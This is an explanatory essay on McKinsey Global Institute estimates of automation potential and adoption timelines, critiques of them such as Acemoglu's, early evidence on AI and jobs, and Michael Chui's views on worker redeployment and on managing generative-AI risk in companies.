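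The fourth step is to account for time and money. Someone has to turn a laboratory technology into a product, and the product has to become cheaper than the worker. Even then, employers don't all buy it at once. Chui said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *McKinsey expert sees robots shifting work, not ending it* (2019) that a technology takes 8 to 28 years to go from first making financial sense to peak adoption. He saw little evidence that this was speeding up.

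Suppose the same booking software becomes cheaper than a receptionist in 2022 in a rich country, but only in 2035 in a poor one, where wages are lower. With Chui's range of 8 to 28 years, adoption would peak between 2030 and 2050 in the rich country and between 2043 and 2063 in the poor one.

Chui gave the example of a San Francisco restaurant where a robot made the hamburgers. He thought they were pretty tasty, but had no idea how the robot could be cheaper than skilled cooks.

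The 2017 study found that existing technology could automate activities taking up about half of the world's working time. It could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations, but in about 60 per cent of occupations it could automate at least 30 per cent of the activities. The study's middle estimate was that half of all work activities would be automated by 2055, with scenarios ranging from 2035 to 2075. Automation on that scale could therefore affect most of a young worker's career or almost none of it, so the date is much less informative than the breakdown by activity.

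### How the estimates changed

Three later reports are easy to confuse with the first because they give similar-looking percentages for different things.

*Jobs lost, jobs gained*, which MGI published in late 2017, was about adoption and estimated how much work automation would displace across 46 countries by 2030. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), by Chui, Hazan and colleagues, updated the estimates of technical potential and adoption dates. It also estimated the economic value of 63 business uses of generative AI. *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), by Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, covered technical potential again, but only for the United States. Chui is the fifth of its seven authors.

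| Report | Technical potential | Forecast adoption | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Harnessing automation*, January 2017 (world)** | About 50% of working time | Half of activities by 2055 (2035–2075) | – |
| ***Jobs lost, jobs gained*, late 2017 (46 countries)** | – | 15% of hours by 2030 in the middle scenario, 30% in the fastest | – |
| ***The economic potential of generative AI*, June 2023 (world)** | 60–70% of working time | Half of activities by 2045 (2030–2060) | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year |
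| ***Agents, robots, and us*, November 2025 (US)** | 57% of working hours | – | $2.9 trillion by 2030 |

The table leaves out some secondary estimates, including the 2017 study's forecast for productivity.

Between 2017 and 2023, MGI moved its middle adoption date ten years earlier, mainly because its researchers raised their ratings of what AI could do with language. MGI had thought that technology might match the median person at understanding language in 2027 at the earliest, but in 2023 it decided that this had already happened. About a quarter of all working time goes on activities that need this capability, so the new rating changed many results. In the invented hotel, the new rating would make the eight hours of answering questions automatable and raise the receptionist's automation potential from 35 to 55 per cent.

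The 57 per cent figure from 2025 covers one country and the earlier range is global, so the difference doesn't mean that the technology got worse after 2023. Yee and colleagues also defined "agents" broadly, as any machines that automate non-physical work, and "robots" as any that automate physical work, whether or not they use AI. They looked at whole workflows as well as separate activities.

They also found that more than 70 per cent of the skills employers want are useful in both automatable and non-automatable work. This is mildly reassuring, because a worker who loses some tasks may be able to use the same skills on others. But it doesn't show that employers will need as many people with those skills.

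The older technical timelines now look too slow. In late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which goes well beyond understanding language as well as the median person does. The adoption dates are harder to judge. A hospital or a bank can take years to change how it works, however good the software is, and much of the world's work is physical. But agents that write software can shorten the time it takes to turn a technology into a usable product, which is one source of delay in the model. The early end of the 2023 range now seems more plausible for office work than it did at the time, but that is hard to claim for building sites and care homes.

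### Objections to the estimates

The most common complaint about these figures is that people misread them. The 2025 report says that its 57 per cent figure is "not a forecast of job losses", and MGI repeated the point in Fortune's *The next competitive edge in business*, calling the number "easily misunderstood". Robotics and Automation News (2025) included the warning, but also reported that about 40 per cent of US jobs were in highly automatable categories, and a reader could easily remember only that. Coverage can also understate the findings. The Star Tribune reported that six in ten occupations could have "up to" 30 per cent of their work automated, when the 2017 study had said at least 30 per cent.

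MGI is right about this, but technical potential still matters for jobs. If a hotel chain automates 35 per cent of its receptionists' hours and has no other work for them, it needs only 65 receptionists for every 100 it had. To keep all 100 busy with the same mix of work, it would need about 54 per cent more business. Whether people lose their jobs therefore depends on demand and on what else employers want them to do, neither of which the technical figure measures.

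A more serious problem is that the capability ratings rest on judgement. Nobody can measure exactly how much emotional understanding a receptionist needs, or say when a machine has reached the median human level of it. The date for language moved from 2027 to 2023, which shows how far a rating can shift once a surprising product appears. The ratings also separate capabilities that people use together, so a machine might pass separate tests of language and emotion and still handle an angry guest badly. The method does let critics see which rating they disagree with and work out what difference it makes, which is harder with a single verdict on a whole occupation.

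Daron Acemoglu, one of Chui's podcast guests, expects much smaller gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of these, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent to get a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

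Chui, Hazan and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. Over ten years that comes to between 1 and 6 per cent. The bottom of McKinsey's range isn't far from Acemoglu's figure, and the top is about nine times that figure, though the measures differ because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment.

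Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks companies will find it worthwhile to automate. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a costly system for one narrow job, while the cost of a general-purpose language model is spread over millions of users. His inputs also predate today's agents, and he left out gains from new products and scientific discoveries. For these reasons his estimate now looks low, but it is still a useful check on the McKinsey figures because it shows how much a large technical potential shrinks when each use has to pay for itself.

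McKinsey's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The 2025 report's $2.9 trillion depends on companies preparing their staff and redesigning their workflows, and the firm sells help with both. In CXOTalk's *AI Research*, an interview from December 2017, Chui acknowledged that some of what MGI knew about AI in business came from colleagues who advised clients on it, and he described change management as "the hard work we do". Those contacts give the researchers information that outsiders lack, but also make them more likely to hear from companies that are already keen on AI. McKinsey's interest doesn't show that any particular number is wrong, but it's a good reason to prefer evidence from people who don't sell the advice.

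### Early evidence on jobs

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. AI chatbots had made almost no difference to the workers' pay or hours by the end of 2024. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

More worryingly, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. The researchers used records from a large US payroll company and compared workers within the same companies, so a bad year for technology firms can't easily explain the result. But they could not assign AI to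 some companies and withhold it from others, so other changes in hiring may have contributed.

The two findings are compatible. If employers stop hiring beginners but keep existing staff on the same pay and hours, the average across all workers would barely change. Both studies also cover a period before the most capable AI agents were available.

Neither result tests the technical potential, which doesn't depend on adoption. They are more relevant to *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, whose middle scenario had automation displacing 15 per cent of working hours by 2030. A 3 per cent time saving among chatbot users is far below that, although that scenario covered all automation, including factory robots and ordinary software. McKinsey's 2026 survey found far fewer AI-related workforce cuts than respondents had expected. So far, the evidence supports Chui's view that adoption is slow for the economy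 as a whole, although the young Americans in the payroll data may be an early exception.

### "Mass redeployment"

Chui's statements on jobs have been fairly consistent. In the CXOTalk interview he cited the finding that technology could automate half of working time and immediately added that "we're not predicting 50% unemployment tomorrow". That month he also appeared on Bloomberg Markets, under the headline "Robot jobs apocalypse predictions are overblown". In April 2019 he told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the great challenge of the coming decades was "not mass unemployment, but mass redeployment", meaning millions of people would have to move into different work.

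He had two main reasons for expecting enough work. One was that demand for labour would grow. He pointed to another billion people joining the world's consumers, ageing populations that need care, and investment in infrastructure and energy. Some cooking, cleaning and childcare that families now do unpaid could also become paid work. These sources of demand came from *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, which modelled only seven, and Chui noted that there were more.

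His other reason was demographic. About half of the economic growth of the previous 50 years had come from more people working, he said, and ageing would take away much of that growth. Countries such as Germany and Japan would therefore need robots and AI as well as all the workers they could get.

The demographic argument shows why a country would want more output, but not why people would have to produce it. If machines could do the new care and infrastructure work more cheaply too, growth could continue without much demand for labour. Chui's conclusion holds only if people stay better or cheaper than machines at a large amount of work. In 2017, that was a reasonable assumption for the next decade or two. It is less safe now, particularly for work done at a computer.

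Chui worried more about how workers would move between jobs. He told CXOTalk that the change might take decades for the economy but would "happen quickly for individual workers". He also said machines might be able to do 20 or 30 per cent of the work even of people with graduate degrees. Nobody, he said, had completely solved the problem of retraining people past the first two decades of life. After talking to a workforce board in a large American city, he was struck by how little the country spent on training adults compared with what it spent on schools and colleges. He cited the precedent of universal high school, which the United States chose to pay for as people moved from farms to factories.

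According to the introduction to *How will automation affect jobs skills and wages* (2018), a McKinsey Global Institute podcast with Chui and Susan Lund, future jobs may require more education. That makes the comparison with the move from farms to factories less comforting, because a displaced 50-year-old office worker can't easily spend four years in education, and a new school system mostly helps the next generation.

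Chui was sceptical of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought people who supported it because they expected mass unemployment were giving up too early. He considered it expensive and poorly targeted for rich countries, and suggested subsidies that reward work, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit for people on low earnings. He was more open to a basic income in developing countries, where it might give people more freedom to choose their work. He also accepted that automation could increase inequality. A wage subsidy would help with that, but only for people who can find a job.

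By 2019 he was putting more weight on political choices. He told the Star Tribune that pay for the same occupation varies widely between states and countries, so low pay for skilled work is partly something a society decides. He also had some sympathy for the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He said they turned out to be right, because productivity rose while workers' pay saw no real gains for decades, and that different choices might have led to a better result.

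### Trust, safety and regulation

Chui's fullest statement on AI risk is *Implementing generative AI with speed and safety*, a McKinsey Quarterly article from March 2024. His co-authors included Ida Kristensen and Oliver Bevan of McKinsey's risk practice, so it isn't possible to say which ideas were his. They wrote for companies that wanted to use generative AI but were nervous about it. In a quick survey of more than 100 organisations, 63 per cent of respondents called introducing generative AI a high or very high priority, but 91 per cent did not feel very prepared to do so responsibly.

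The article divides risks into eight categories. Four of them affect a company even if it never uses generative AI:

- attacks with AI-written malware;
- deepfakes of its staff or brand;
- suppliers that use AI without its knowledge;
- AI developers that train models on its text, images or music.

The authors advise companies to start with a quick review of these outside threats and repeat it at least twice a year. A company should then list the risks of each planned use, set up a group to make decisions about them, and train everyone involved. The executive in charge of a project makes the first risk assessment, and a group that includes legal and compliance staff checks it because the executive usually wants the project to go ahead.

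Their main example is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about benefits. It could ask the employee to clarify a vague question, work without access to personal data, refuse questions outside its subject, and cite its sources so people can check the answer. The authors say that most companies were also keeping a person between the system and the customer, and that users should learn not to accept an answer just because a machine gave it.

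This advice is sensible for a chatbot but protects people less well from an agent. A wrong answer about parental leave does no harm if the employee checks the source first, but an agent that changes payroll records may do the damage before anyone looks. A person who must approve hundreds of its actions a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The article also recommends "red team" tests, in which staff deliberately try to make a system fail, and these are at least as useful for agents as for chatbots.

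Chui told the Star Tribune in 2019 that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. He used this example of such a failure to explain why driverless cars would take time to spread.

The McKinsey Quarterly article mentions President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act as rules companies would have to keep up with, but doesn't say whether either was too strict or too weak. It has one sentence on the wider debate over whether developing AI is possible or desirable, and takes no side. Neither the article nor the 2017 and 2019 interviews discuss alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The government policies Chui discusses in the interviews concern training, pay and income support.
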